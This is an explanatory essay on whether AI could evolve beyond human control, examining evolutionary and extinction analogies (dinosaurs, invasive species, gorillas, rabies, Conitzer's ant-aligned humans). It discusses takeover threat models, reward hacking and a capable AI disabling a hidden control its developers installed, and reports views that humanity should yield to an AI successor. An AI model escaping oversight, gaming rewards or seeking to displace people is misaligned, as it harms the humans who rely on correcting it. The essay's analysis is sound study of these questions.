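# Could AI evolve beyond human control or understanding? The argument and the analogy with biological evolution

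## What it means for machines to evolve beyond human control or understanding

The idea that machines could evolve beyond human control or understanding is now applied mainly to artificial intelligence (AI). It predicts that, over successive versions, AI systems will become impossible for people to stop or redirect, or impossible for them to explain. Its defenders often argue from biology. Some cite precedents, such as the mammals that flourished after the dinosaurs died out. Others argue that natural selection changes any population whose members vary and pass on their traits, so it might change machines too. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes a current version of the worry, in which natural selection among AI systems favours selfish traits and the systems eventually displace humanity.

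### From Butler to artificial life

The argument is almost as old as Darwin's theory. The English writer Samuel Butler obtained *On the Origin of Species* shortly after he arrived in New Zealand, according to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter on mechanisation and evolution in the nineteenth century. On 13 June 1863 a Christchurch newspaper, The Press, printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, which he signed "Cellarius". Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life, with the lever as its common ancestor. He wrote that watches descend from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and might one day drive clocks to extinction. He argued that people were creating their own successors by giving machines more and more power to regulate themselves, and that over the ages humans would become the inferior race.

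Butler also conjectured that machines would treat people kindly, as people on the whole treat horses and dogs, because machines would need people to feed them, repair them and build new ones. But he said this dependence would last only until machines could reproduce without help, and he already saw machinery producing other machinery. The comparison with livestock is weak support for kindness, since farmers depend on their sheep and still slaughter them. Butler replied to this difficulty that machines could not eat people. Even so, dependence gives the stronger side a reason to keep the weaker one in existence, but not necessarily to treat it well. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, have since modelled the conjecture mathematically and found that the answer depends on certain conditions.

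The letter ends with a call to destroy every machine immediately. Its tone is playful, so readers cannot be sure how much of it Butler meant.

The mathematician Alan Turing reached a similar conclusion by an argument that does not depend on natural selection. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, he observed that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other. At some stage, therefore, "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in Butler's novel *Erewhon*. The remark is brief and partly satirical, and *Irony with a Point*, a study of Turing's irony, places it in a passage about intellectuals who would fear for their jobs.

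Farmer and Belin (1991), in *Artificial Life*, judged that the arrival of artificial organisms would be the most significant event since the emergence of human beings. They expected it within fifty to a hundred years. People would design the first such organisms, which would then reproduce and change into something else, and economic incentives would bring them about whether or not scientists chose to study them. Farmer and Belin were most frightened of self-reproducing war machines, which people might be unable to dismantle once they were in place, even if they agreed to do so. But they also thought that humans might be the first species to create its own successor, and that shunning artificial life without deeper thought showed "a shallow anthropocentrism".

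### Four claims

Turing's "therefore" takes him from growing ability to loss of control in a single step. Butler goes from a forecast of machine supremacy straight to a call for war. At least four claims are in play in such passages, and each needs its own support:

- Machines will surpass human ability.
- People will cease to understand them: nobody will be able to explain why a system does what it does, or predict what it will do in new conditions.
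- People will cease to control them: nobody will be able to stop, correct or redirect a system, including when the system or its users would rather continue.
- People ought, or ought not, to govern them.

A machine can surpass human ability without being beyond human understanding, and it can be beyond understanding without being beyond control. A pocket calculator is better than anyone at long division, yet engineers understand it completely. Doctors used ether for generations before anyone could explain how it worked, but they could still stop the dose. People can also understand something they cannot control, as when astronomers predict the path of a comet decades ahead but cannot steer it.

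Control is also distinct from the right to rule. An army may control a province for years without any right to rule it, while the government it drove out keeps that right. The distinction also appears in the history of the idea. Butler, Farmer and Belin all foresaw a machine successor to humanity, but Butler calls for war on the machines in his letter, while Farmer and Belin ask people to shape their successors well.

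Machines that people cannot understand, or that surpass them, can be harder to control, even though neither condition entails a loss of control. An engineer who cannot explain a fault will have trouble correcting it. A system that is better than people at breaking into computers may be able to stop them from switching it off, which skill at chess would not help it do. People can also lose control without being outwitted. Hendrycks and colleagues treat the difficulty of controlling agents far more intelligent than humans as one risk, and include evolutionary pressure in a separate risk, the competition that pushes companies and states to hand decisions over to AI.

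### Three conditions for natural selection

The word "evolve" needs the same care. The geneticist Richard Lewontin supplied what Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls perhaps the most commonly cited summary of how natural selection works. In *The Units of Selection* (1970), Lewontin reduced Darwin's scheme to three principles:

1. Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour (variation).
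2. Different variants survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness).
3. Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to future generations (fitness is heritable).

While all three conditions hold, the population changes. Fitness here means how many copies or descendants a variant leaves compared with its rivals, not how good it is.

Lewontin pointed out that the principles do not require genes or any other particular mechanism of inheritance, and that a population would evolve just as well if offspring acquired their traits through culture. Evolution also does not require competition for resources. In his example, two bacterial strains grow in more broth than they can use. If one divides faster, its share of the population rises, although neither strain takes anything from the other.

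Evolution does not require intentions either, as an experiment by Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues shows. They put RNA, a molecule that can serve as a template for copies of itself, into a cell-free solution with its building blocks and a copying enzyme. Copying errors produced mutants, one of which resisted a chemical that slows the copying. Both the mutant and the original doubled every minute without the chemical, but with it the mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1 minutes, so the mutant took over. The population changed as if it had adapted to a threat, although RNA has no intentions.

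The textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* recommends reading a later wording of Lewontin's principles as a conditional statement: if a population meets the conditions, one should expect it to evolve. Someone would still have to check whether a given population of AI systems meets them.

### What would count in AI

Inheritance has the clearest meaning. Developers often take a finished model and train it further on a narrower task, a step called fine-tuning. The new model starts with the old one's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model behaves. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) builds a formal family tree in which every model except the root is fine-tuned from exactly one parent. Developers can also pass down code and training data, for instance by training a new model on an older one's answers. A line of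 systems connected in any of these ways is a lineage.

Variation would be differences in behaviour that go with differences in what the systems pass on. Differential copying would mean that some variants end up with more running copies, or more descendants, because of how they behave. If a model spreads only because its owner spends more on advertising, selection has not favoured any trait of the model. No system has to aim at any of this. Lo and Zhao note that AI lineages replicate through deployment and vary through training without any intention to reproduce.

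Many such family trees already exist. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) examined 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main public platform for sharing them. One tree of 147 models starts from an IBM language model. That model had eighteen children, five made by fine-tuning and thirteen by quantization, which compresses a model by storing its weights less precisely. Only two of the eighteen had descendants. Models from the same family resembled each other more than randomly paired models did.

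This is good evidence of variation, inheritance and unequal numbers of descendants, but weaker evidence of selection. Laufer and colleagues measured resemblance mainly from the labels and documentation attached to each model, such as its licence, language and task, which are only indirect evidence of how it behaves. The trees also don't show why some models have many children and others have none, and a famous name may explain this as well as any trait.

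### How fast selection works

A worked example gives a sense of the speeds. Suppose that a variant makes up 1% of a population and leaves 10% more copies per generation than everything else. The convenient quantity is the odds, the ratio of the variant to the rest, which starts at 1 to 99. Each generation multiplies the odds by 1.1, so that after *t* generations

odds = (1/99) × 1.1^*t*.

The variant makes up half the population when the odds equal 1, which happens when 1.1^*t* = 99, or *t* = ln 99 / ln 1.1 ≈ 48 generations. It spreads slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again, reaching about 9% of the population after 24 generations and about 91% after 72.

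Forty-eight generations take about 1,200 years at 25 years per generation, roughly the human figure, but only about seven weeks at one generation a day. Larger advantages make the change much faster. Lewontin cites evening primroses in which one type of pollen outcompetes another by 2.7 to 1, and calculates that, if nothing worked against it, such an advantage would cut the losing gene's frequency to a tenth in 2.3 generations.

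The calculation assumes constant fitness and a supply of new generations, and AI may not satisfy either assumption. The resistant RNA had no advantage when the chemical was absent, and an AI variant could lose its advantage as soon as rivals copied the trait or a developer patched it. Copying a file takes seconds, but an evolutionary generation requires variants to run, differ in their success and leave different numbers of successors, which takes chips, electricity and usually customers. The IBM family spanned five generations when Laufer and colleagues took their snapshot.

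Selection takes even longer when the better variant starts out rare. A variant that starts at one in a million, with the same 10% advantage, needs about 145 generations to make up half the population. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, prove more generally that when selection is the only force, so that no new variants arise, a population can take arbitrarily long to adapt if the better variant is rare enough at the start.

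### Selection and redesign

People also use "evolve" to mean change by redesign, as when they say that the car has evolved since 1950. If a company finds its chatbot too flattering, retrains it and replaces every copy overnight, the chatbot has changed by redesign. The arithmetic of odds doesn't apply, because the new version goes from 0% to 100% in one step. Selection occurs if a thousand firms each try several chatbots and tend to renew the flattering ones. Flattery then spreads, although no individual chatbot has changed and nobody set out to spread it.

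Farmer and Belin drew this distinction using an idea from Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, the French naturalist who held that animals pass on traits they acquire during life. They wrote that biological inheritance does not work that way, but that culture does and artificial organisms could. They gave the example of a giraffe that sees the use of a longer neck and engineers one for its offspring. They expected such change to be far faster than Darwinian evolution, because design replaces random guessing. They also saw that designed change is easy to confuse with Darwinian evolution. Computer viruses of their day fell into family trees with clear lines of descent, yet programmers made most of the changes from one version to the next.

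In the Hugging Face data, Laufer and colleagues found that sibling models were on average more alike than parent and child. Independent random changes would produce the opposite pattern, because two sets of changes separate siblings and only one separates a child from its parent. The finding suggests redesign, with developers making similar changes on purpose.

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, by Lo and Zhao, uses a model to compare selection alone, selection plus inherited learning, and redesign, in which agents generate variants of themselves, test them and keep the best. Redesign is the fastest if learning is effective enough. But if the test measures the wrong thing, trying more variants only brings the agents to the wrong behaviour sooner. The stakes are higher if AI systems do the redesigning and each generation helps to build a more capable one, a scenario called an intelligence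 explosion.

*Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which variants spread by their own success in an open environment. Butler's machines fit the breeder scenario, because he proposed that usefulness to people had played the part among machines that natural selection plays among plants and animals. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) likewise assumes that people will, at least initially, decide which AI systems receive computing resources and so which lineages grow. A breeder scenario becomes an ecosystem scenario if people stop making those decisions or if their decisions stop having an effect, and neither change requires any system to become more capable.

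## Dinosaurs, mammals and other species that were replaced

Many people who expect machines to displace humanity cite the dinosaurs rather than Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. The descriptive version of this comparison is a prediction that humans will lose their place because dominant species always do. The normative version is the claim that humans have no right to govern AI because dinosaurs would have had no right to govern mammals.

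### Who has made the comparison

Robert Jastrow's *Toward an Intelligence Beyond Man's*, an essay for Time magazine in the late 1970s, was a serious early statement of the descriptive form. Jastrow, who directed NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, reported that computing power had grown tenfold every eight years since 1946, or about a third each year, while the human brain's overall size had not changed for 100,000 years. From the record of the past, he expected a new species to surpass humans as humans had surpassed *Homo erectus*, and he thought it was more likely to be made of silicon than flesh. The history of life contributed little to the forecast, as his timetable shows. He expected computers to begin matching the brain's reasoning power in the 1990s because of trends in hardware, but the history of life suggested to him that the successor would take about a million years to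 evolve.

In a later book, *The Enchanted Loom*, he went further and claimed that life shows "a seemingly inexorable trend toward greater intelligence in the higher animals". A palaeontologist quoted the passage and attacked it in *The New York Review of Books* in 1982.

Jastrow's example in the essay was an extinct human relative. The version with dinosaurs is a commonplace of lighter writing. A 2026 opinion column in the Argentine outlet Perfil has humans taking over from *Tyrannosaurus rex* as lords of creation, and puts AI on the list of things that might end their reign. Everyday English helps the comparison along. People call an old-fashioned colleague a dinosaur, or a parent who refuses to understand the internet, as a columnist complains in The Indian Express' *Can humans survive as long as dinosaurs, so often mocked as obsolete?*

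The normative form of the argument appears mainly in passing remarks, without a careful defence. *Excerpt from Ishmael by Daniel Quinn…*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, contains something close to it. Its author reasons that dinosaurs might still be the highest form of consciousness on Earth if the asteroid had missed, and wonders whether people who try so hard to preserve humanity might block the next step up the evolutionary ladder. The author adds that this is not a call to bring about humanity's end. Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, describes a small but growing number of people who go further and regard humanity as a stepping stone. One of them, Dan Faggella, holds that people have a moral duty to bring about a superior species and then step aside. Shapiro once believed something similar but now disagrees.

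### What happened to the dinosaurs

The word "dinosaur" covers many species, most of which died out long before the mass extinction 66 million years ago. *Stegosaurus* lived about 150 million years ago and *Tyrannosaurus* about 68 to 66 million years ago, so more time separates the two than separates *Tyrannosaurus* from us. The group stayed dominant for well over a hundred million years while individual species appeared and died out. Anyone who argues that "dominant species" are always replaced therefore needs to specify whether they are comparing humans to one dinosaur species or to the whole group.

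Dinosaurs appeared about 230 million years ago. The first mammals, or animals very close to them, existed by about 205 million years ago, and the two groups shared the land for about 140 million years. About two-thirds of the history of mammals had passed before the asteroid struck. Most mammals of the time were small, but not all of them lived in hiding. *Repenomamus*, which was about the size of a badger, lived in China around 125 million years ago, and one fossil has a young dinosaur in its stomach.

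The asteroid hit 66 million years ago. In *What if the dinosaurs didn't go extinct?*, the palaeontologist Nick Longrich recounts that dust and soot darkened the sky and photosynthesis stopped. The plants died, and then the animals that ate them. Birds, a branch of the dinosaurs, survived. Today there are about 11,000 species of birds and roughly 6,500 species of mammals.

Mammals nearly shared the fate of the non-avian dinosaurs. In *Severe Extinction and Rapid Recovery of Mammals across the Cretaceous–Palaeogene Boundary*, Longrich, Scriberras and Wills (2016) examined North American fossils from before and after the asteroid impact. They found that four of 59 mammal species survived. Widespread and common species were the most likely to survive. Within about 300,000 years, the region had twice as many mammal species as before the impact.

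The older account is that dinosaurs suppressed mammals, which diversified only after the dinosaurs died out. Grossnickle and Newham (2016) tested this account in *Therian Mammals Experience an Ecomorphological Radiation during the Late Cretaceous*. Therians include the ancestors of today's placental and marsupial mammals. The shape of a mammal's molars indicates its diet, so a wider range of shapes suggests a wider range of diets. They found that the range of shapes began to widen 10 to 20 million years before the asteroid impact, while dinosaurs were still around. It narrowed just after the impact, probably because specialised feeders died out and generalists survived.

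In *Mammaliaform Extinctions as a Driver of the Morphological Radiation of Cenozoic Mammals*, Brocklehurst and colleagues (2021) concluded that the ancestors of modern mammals were held back mainly by other, older branches of the mammal family. Those branches had already produced gliders, swimmers and burrowers during the age of dinosaurs, while the ancestors of modern mammals remained fairly uniform. Both groups lived among dinosaurs, so dinosaurs alone can't easily explain the difference. The ancestors of modern mammals began to evolve new ways of life after most of their mammal rivals died out. Dinosaurs may still have kept mammals small, since mammals grew much larger soon after the mass extinction.

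Intelligence doesn't seem to explain why mammals replaced the dinosaurs either. Bertrand and colleagues (2022) scanned fossil skulls for *Brawn before Brains in Placental Mammals after the End-Cretaceous Extinction* and found that the brains of placental mammals at first shrank relative to their bodies, because their bodies grew faster. Relatively large brains evolved about ten million years later, when mammals already filled the forests and had begun to compete with one another.

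### What the dinosaurs can tell us about AI

Mammals did not defeat the dinosaurs, so the case is a poor precedent for a cleverer newcomer winning a contest. Dinosaurs also had no part in making mammals, whereas people choose what data an AI system learns from, test it, and decide whether to release it. This gives people influence over the system, although developers do not write a modern one line by line and may not know how it will behave. Dinosaurs could neither foresee the asteroid nor do anything about it. People can foresee some dangers and prepare for them, though they might still fail to do so. In September 2022, for example, NASA tested a defence against asteroids by crashing a spacecraft into a small one, which shortened its orbit by about half an hour.

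As a piece of statistics the descriptive form is also weak. Suppose that a mammal species lasts a million years on average, which is a common rough figure, and that it is equally likely to die out in any year. Its chance of dying out within the next century is then

1 − e^(−100/1,000,000) ≈ 0.0001,

or about one in ten thousand. Someone who puts the danger from AI much higher than that must be relying on facts about AI, and those facts have to carry the argument.

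The normative form has a further difficulty, because dinosaurs never governed mammals in a way that could be morally right or wrong. The comparison works only if we imagine a dinosaur that could have foreseen the mammals' future and prevented it. That dinosaur would have had its own young to protect, and the fact that mammals later produced Mozart does not show that it would have been obliged to let them take over the Earth.

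The dinosaurs show that long dominance does not guarantee survival. They had been the largest land animals for well over a hundred million years, but large bodies that need a lot of food are a disadvantage when plants stop growing. Humans' position also depends on particular conditions, one of which is that nothing else on Earth reasons as well as they do. If that changes, their past success will not protect them.

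### The ladder of evolution

The Effective Altruism Forum post spoke of a next step up the ladder of evolution, and Jastrow's reasoning rests on the same idea, that life climbs steadily towards intelligence and so something above us is due. Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, an essay for Wired, argues that there is no ladder. He says evolution is better pictured as a disc that spreads outward from the earliest life at the centre, with every living species on the rim. On his view, bacteria, cockroaches and humans are equally evolved, because the ancestors of each have reproduced successfully for some three billion years without a break.

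The palaeontologist in The New York Review of Books had made the same point against Jastrow. Most multicellular creatures are insects, which have done very well without any general rise in intelligence, and bacteria and blue-green algae were the only life for five-sixths of its history. Even the branch that led to humans went through long stable periods and unpredictable changes. The reviewer asked whether tyrannosaurs, if they had survived, would now praise sharp teeth as the universal measure of progress.

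What came after the dinosaurs supports this, because whole groups of later mammals also died out. National Geographic's *Troodon sapiens?* gives the example of the mesonychids, which were early hoofed meat-eaters. Longrich doubts that surviving dinosaurs would have produced anything like a human. Different animals start with different constraints, and human-like intelligence may have required starting with a mammal, followed by some luck. If so, evolution has no set next step that people could block by looking after themselves.

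Superhuman AI could still be possible even though evolution is not a ladder. The same reviewer thought it conceivable that computers would match human wit and insight, but preferred to call this a break in the Earth's history rather than part of a trend. He also objected that a direction in biology could not carry over to industry because computers do not breed. That objection is weaker now that developers derive models from earlier ones, in family trees of the kind that Laufer and colleagues mapped, although such descent does not imply a trend towards intelligence.

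Kelly extends his argument from evolution to minds. He argues that "smarter than humans" means nothing because intelligence has many dimensions. A squirrel, he says, can remember where it put several thousand acorns, and no single machine beats an average person at everything. In *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) agrees that any single measure of intelligence can be disputed and that AI does not think as people do, but he draws the opposite conclusion. He compares AI to a submarine, which does not swim like a fish but still goes faster. Smith points out that AI can now win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and solve some open problems unaided, which most people cannot do.

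Smith's argument is stronger than Kelly's on the question of control. A rival could push people aside without being better than them at everything. Humans are slower than horses and weaker than gorillas, but they control both because they are better at the few things that matter for control, such as planning together and making weapons. Kelly's point is useful for showing that a general intelligence score may be a poor measure of the particular abilities that would let a system resist control.

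### When North and South America met

In *Robot* (1999), the robotics researcher Hans Moravec, who looks forward to machines as humanity's descendants, wrote that species almost never survive an encounter with superior competitors. His example was South America, which was once an island continent full of marsupials, including pouched equivalents of rats, deer and tigers. By his account, after the isthmus of Panama rose, northern placental mammals with slightly better metabolisms, reproductive systems and nervous systems eliminated almost all the marsupials within a few thousand years. He expected superior robots to do the same to humans in a completely free market.

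Parts of this account are wrong. South America's native hoofed animals, sloths and armadillos were all placentals. The exchange also took millions of years. The land bridge is usually thought to have been completed about three million years ago, although some geologists have argued for 13 to 15 million. Relatives of the raccoon crossed several million years before most other northern mammals, and they seem to have settled successfully because no native species filled the role of large omnivore.

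Moravec was right that the outcome was lopsided. Almost half of South America's living mammals descend from northern immigrants, while only about a tenth of North America's descend from southern ones, such as opossums, porcupines and armadillos. A common explanation was that the northern immigrants split into many new species after reaching the south. *Disproportionate Extinction of South American Mammals Drove the Asymmetry of the Great American Biotic Interchange* (Carrillo et al., 2020) used fossils to estimate how fast species on each side arose, migrated and died out. It traced the imbalance mainly to heavier extinction among southern mammals, which left fewer of them to travel north.

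The cause of those extinctions is less clear. Søren Faurby, one of the researchers, told Courthouse News that northern carnivores appear to have been more efficient predators than marsupials, perhaps because of more specialised teeth or larger brains, and that many native animals might not have survived their arrival. This comes closest to supporting Moravec, but the team also considered changes in habitat. The dates also count against the simplest version of his argument. According to an article in The Conversation, South American mammals were already in decline by about five million years ago. The sparassodonts, the native pouched predators, were largely gone before the northern carnivores that supposedly outcompeted them arrived, and the two groups "probably never even met". Today's South American foxes and small cats descend from animals that moved into vacant territory.

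Both accounts can be partly right. New predators may have harmed southern prey even if they never competed with southern predators. Some native southern species survived long after the bridge formed. *Toxodon*, which looked something like a rhinoceros, was still alive when people reached the continent.

Moravec's general rule is no better supported than his example. Sax and Gaines (2008), in *Species Invasions and Extinction*, reviewed the effects of introduced species on islands. About 2,000 foreign plant species had established themselves in New Zealand, roughly as many as the natives, and only three native plants were known to have died out. Land birds suffered far more, chiefly because introduced predators ate them. Sax and Gaines warned that some plants may still be slowly dying out. On present evidence, though, competition from a newcomer is much less deadly than predation. What an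 AI system would do with people and the things they need therefore matters more than whether it outperforms them.

### After humans arrived

The Effective Altruism Forum post *Paleontological study of extinctions supports AI as a existential threat to humanity*, by the user kpurens, uses humans as the precedent. Large animals disappeared soon after people reached new continents and islands, and kpurens takes this as evidence that an intelligent newcomer can cause extinctions quickly.

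In *Assessing the Causes of Late Pleistocene Extinctions on the Continents* (2004), Barnosky and colleagues counted how many genera (groups of closely related species) of large mammals each continent lost. Australia lost 88%, South America 83% and North America 72%, while Africa, where humans evolved, lost about 18%. Some of these losses could be due to climate change rather than humans. Kpurens answers that the American animals had survived many similar changes of climate before people came. That is a good argument, but the last such change coincided with human arrival in the Americas, and researchers still disagree about how much each contributed. Islands give cleaner evidence. New Zealand's moa, flightless birds that could weigh over 200 kilograms, died out within about two centuries of the first settlement around 1300, while the climate changed little.

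Such an extinction can happen without anyone intending it. In *A Multispecies Overkill Simulation of the End-Pleistocene Megafaunal Mass Extinction*, John Alroy (2001) simulated the arrival of hunters in North America. He assumed that the human population grew slowly and that hunters took animals at random, with modest effort. The simulation correctly predicted whether 32 of 41 species would survive. Large animals breed slowly, so even a small extra loss each year can push deaths above births. The simulated hunters wiped out mammoths without singling them out, over so many generations that people might not have noticed the decline.

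This case fits the worry about AI better than that of the dinosaurs, because the newcomer's abilities caused the harm. However, the animals had no warning and no influence over the people who came. Kpurens ends hopefully, observing that African animals evolved alongside humans and fared better, and that dogs formed a partnership with humans. Neither example is very reassuring. African animals had about two million years, over hundreds of thousands of generations, to adapt to tool-using hunters, while new AI systems appear every few months. Dogs did well by accepting domestication, which Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* defines as control over an animal's reproduction.

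Perhaps a dozen human-like species have existed over several million years, and only ours remains. A commenter under the post says that our ancestors displaced all the others. Nobody knows whether this is true of most of them, and interbreeding, climate and small populations may all have contributed to the extinction of the Neanderthals. The Neanderthals are still an uncomfortable case, because they died out even though they made tools and controlled fire.

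### The gorilla problem

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell used a living animal, the gorilla, for the analogy. He observed that, some ten million years ago, the ancestors of gorillas accidentally gave rise to the lineage that led to humans. Gorillas now have only the future that humans allow them. The "gorilla problem" is whether people can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world that contains machines much more intelligent than they are. The phrase is now in general use, and Campanella (2024) reports wide agreement that people must keep control of the technology to avoid being demoted to the status of gorillas.

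Russell's comparison does not require hostile machines or human extinction. After decades of protection, mountain gorillas passed 1,000 in a count published in 2018, and their numbers have been growing. They are still in the position Russell describes, because the rangers, governments and tourists who decided to protect them could decide otherwise. In terms of the four claims in the previous section, gorillas have lost control even where they have survived and kept their forest.

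The weak point of the gorilla problem is the phrase "gave rise". Gorillas and humans descend from a common ancestor, which did not know what its offspring would become and could not have selected among them. Russell himself says this happened by accident, and he thinks people can do better by designing machines to be uncertain about what humans want. The gorilla problem therefore describes an outcome well, but it provides no evidence about how likely that outcome is when the weaker party designs the stronger one and knows the danger.

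Smith observes that people mostly keep pets that are smaller and weaker than they are, so that they can train them and, if necessary, restrain them. When his pet rabbit bit his finger by accident, he needed only a plaster, but a tiger making the same mistake would have killed him. Until now, people have never had to apply the same rule to intelligence. The wildlife writer Lyle Lewis (2026) points out that wild animals have long lived with a more powerful intelligence, humans, who take their resources and remove them when they get in the way. This is a fair description of what people have done, but it does not show whether AI systems would have similar needs. Humans clear forests for food and land, while machines would need electricity, metals and physical space.

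### Parasites and babies

Something with far less intelligence, or none, can sometimes affect how a more intelligent being behaves. The rabies virus makes only five proteins. It travels along the nerves to the brain, and the infection often makes an animal aggressive and unable to swallow while the virus builds up in its saliva. A bite then passes the virus on, and viruses that reach new hosts leave more copies.

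Rabies shows that a simple thing can exploit a complicated one. This falls well short of control, because the virus pushes behaviour in one fixed direction and cannot stop or redirect it. The virus also usually kills its host within days of the first symptoms, whereas people would want to keep a useful machine running. Its ability to change behaviour evolved over many generations of viruses, nearly all of which failed. Humans have worked out how rabies spreads and have eliminated the canine form from many countries by vaccinating dogs. An intelligent host that finds out how something is steering it can try to stop it, and a capable AI system might do the same with a hidden control that its developers had installed.

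Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, prefers another example. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he said that the only model we have of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. He argued that developers should therefore try to give AI systems something like maternal instincts, so that the systems would care about people even after becoming more powerful than them. He admitted that he did not know how to do this technically.

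A mother does respond to her baby's crying even when she would rather sleep, and Hinton's example is better than rabies because her response serves the baby's interests and need not harm her. But evolution, not the baby, gave her that disposition. Over a long period, mothers who neglected their infants left fewer descendants, and culture has reinforced the disposition. It also has limits. In *Mother Nature* (1999), the anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy collected extensive evidence that mothers under severe pressure have abandoned their infants, on a large scale in some eighteenth-century European cities.

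The baby also has only limited control over its mother. It can summon her, but she decides what it eats, where it sleeps and what it may play with. People in that position might be safe and well looked after, but they would have no say in the large decisions. Most parents aim to raise children who no longer need them, whereas people would never grow up to be the equals of their machines. The AI researcher Fei-Fei Li objected to Hinton's framing at the same conference and argued for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Hinton might answer that good care is the best the weaker party can hope for. If he is right, the analogy shows how people could be safe after losing control of AI.

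### Humans who work for ants

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Vincent Conitzer imagines that ants have aligned humans with themselves, and asks whether the weaker party would be content after shaping the stronger. Alignment here means that the humans do what the ants would want, by the ants' own concepts, which is narrower than taking good care of them. He sets aside how the ants could have done this and whether aligning AI with humans is technically possible. The paper makes its argument through seven short memoirs by ant-aligned humans, each describing an attempt to fix a fault in an earlier arrangement.

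In the first scenario, humans build bridges for their colony and spear anteaters. They never develop science, so they don't know what to do when a disease strikes the ants' colonies. In the second, humans have more freedom and are rewarded for killing anteaters. They farm anteaters, release them beside the colonies and kill them at the last moment, and some ants die. AI researchers call this reward hacking: the system earns the reward in a way that defeats its purpose. Conitzer's ants could not have foreseen the farming, and nobody could explain it to them afterwards, whereas discussions of AI often present such failures as ones we should have foreseen.

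The next three arrangements restrict what humans may do. In the first of these, humans may study freely but must act as before, so they identify the fungus that is killing the ants but carry on building bridges. In the second, they may only pass on information. They tell the ants where food and predators are, but cannot explain infection. In the third, they may act on their theories only if the ants would recognise the action. They steer infected ants away from the nest but may not use an antifungal drug, and many colonies collapse.

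The sixth arrangement removes most restrictions and protects only what ants value. Humans spread across the galaxy to defend the Ant Hill, which they may not alter or move, so the ants never leave Earth. In the seventh, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It decides they would like to travel close to the speed of light, so that time passes more slowly for them and they can watch other colonies develop. Conitzer doubts that the Council's question has an answer, because ants that could understand relativity would be very different ants. The Council may simply be imposing its own view of what is good for them.

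The memoirs share a dilemma. If the ants allow only what they can understand, they lose most of the help humans could give, including the cure. If they allow more, they are no longer meaningfully steering. Their limited understanding therefore limits their control, even when the stronger party is entirely loyal. The examples of rabies and the mother's instincts do not resolve this problem, because even a perfectly devoted servant has to know what its master wants in situations the master cannot conceive of.

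How far the argument applies depends on whether the gap between people and AI would resemble the gap between people and ants. Conitzer offers the ant comparison only as a picture of extreme superintelligence, and he points out that humans and ants both evolved, whereas we created AI. The most important difference is that people have language. A patient who knows no biochemistry can still ask a doctor what a drug does, seek a second opinion and refuse the treatment. If AI ends up only somewhat beyond the best human experts, people could weigh in on decisions with effort and help, and most of the memoirs would not apply. Conitzer doubts that the gap will stay that small, noting that a century after quantum physics began, people have made little progress towards understanding it intuitively. That is some evidence of a limit to human understanding, although physicists who lack the intuition still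 use the theory to make reliable predictions and build lasers.

He also allows that more modest AI systems could be dangerous, overwhelming people through speed, scale or engineering skill while understanding much of the world less well than they do. He finds this more realistic than a superintelligence that is only slightly ahead of people. Existing alignment research may suit these modest systems well. For an intelligence that is to us as we are to ants, he suggests that alignment may be "philosophy-complete", meaning that solving it really well would require solving the other problems of philosophy too. One of these is whether there are moral facts that a superintelligence could discover without being taught them. If there are, people might trust it to find them, although they might dislike what it found.

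Gregory Stock, in *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!*, is more relaxed about the comparison with ants. He thinks people might seem like ants to a superintelligence within 200 years. It could dispose of them easily, or even by accident, but he thinks it would have no need to because they are so useful. As with Butler's machines, people would be protected only as long as the superintelligence needed them.

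Apart from Conitzer's imaginary ants, the weaker party in these precedents never deliberately shaped the stronger one, whereas AI developers are trying to do so.

| Precedent | Did the weaker party make the stronger? | Did they compete? | What decided the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dinosaurs and mammals | No | Perhaps, over some 140 million years together | An asteroid impact |
| South and North American mammals | No | Some did; some supposed rivals probably never met | Heavier extinction in the south, for reasons still in dispute |
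| Large animals and arriving humans | No | Sometimes; many were prey | Hunting and slow breeding, with climate a disputed factor on the continents |
| Gorillas and humans | No; they share an ancestor | Yes, for land | Human decisions about hunting, forests and protection |
| Rabies virus and its host | No | No; the virus exploits the host | Effects on the brain that natural selection favoured, and later vaccines |
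| Baby and mother | No; the mother made the baby | Partly, for her time and energy | A disposition to care, from evolution and culture |
| Ants and humans, as Conitzer imagines them | They set the humans' aims, by means he leaves open | No | Whether humans could act on knowledge that ants cannot grasp |

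## Human beings as a product that escaped evolution's aim

Another argument from biology, separate from the gorilla problem, draws on how humans came to want what they want. It compares the process that trains an AI to evolution, and the AI to humans. Natural selection favoured whatever led our ancestors to leave more descendants, yet people use contraception and sweeten their coffee with sucralose, which provides almost no energy. Similarly, developers could train an AI for one thing and end up with an AI that wants something else.

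Natural selection favoured what biologists call inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly the number of copies of its genes that an animal passes on, including copies it helps its relatives pass on. Hardly anyone wants this for its own sake. People want food, sex, friends and children, and for most of human history those desires led to descendants fairly reliably. The argument would apply even to an AI system without rivals, because the mismatch between what is selected for and the goals that result arises during training and does not depend on competition among finished systems.

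### How training could produce an unintended goal

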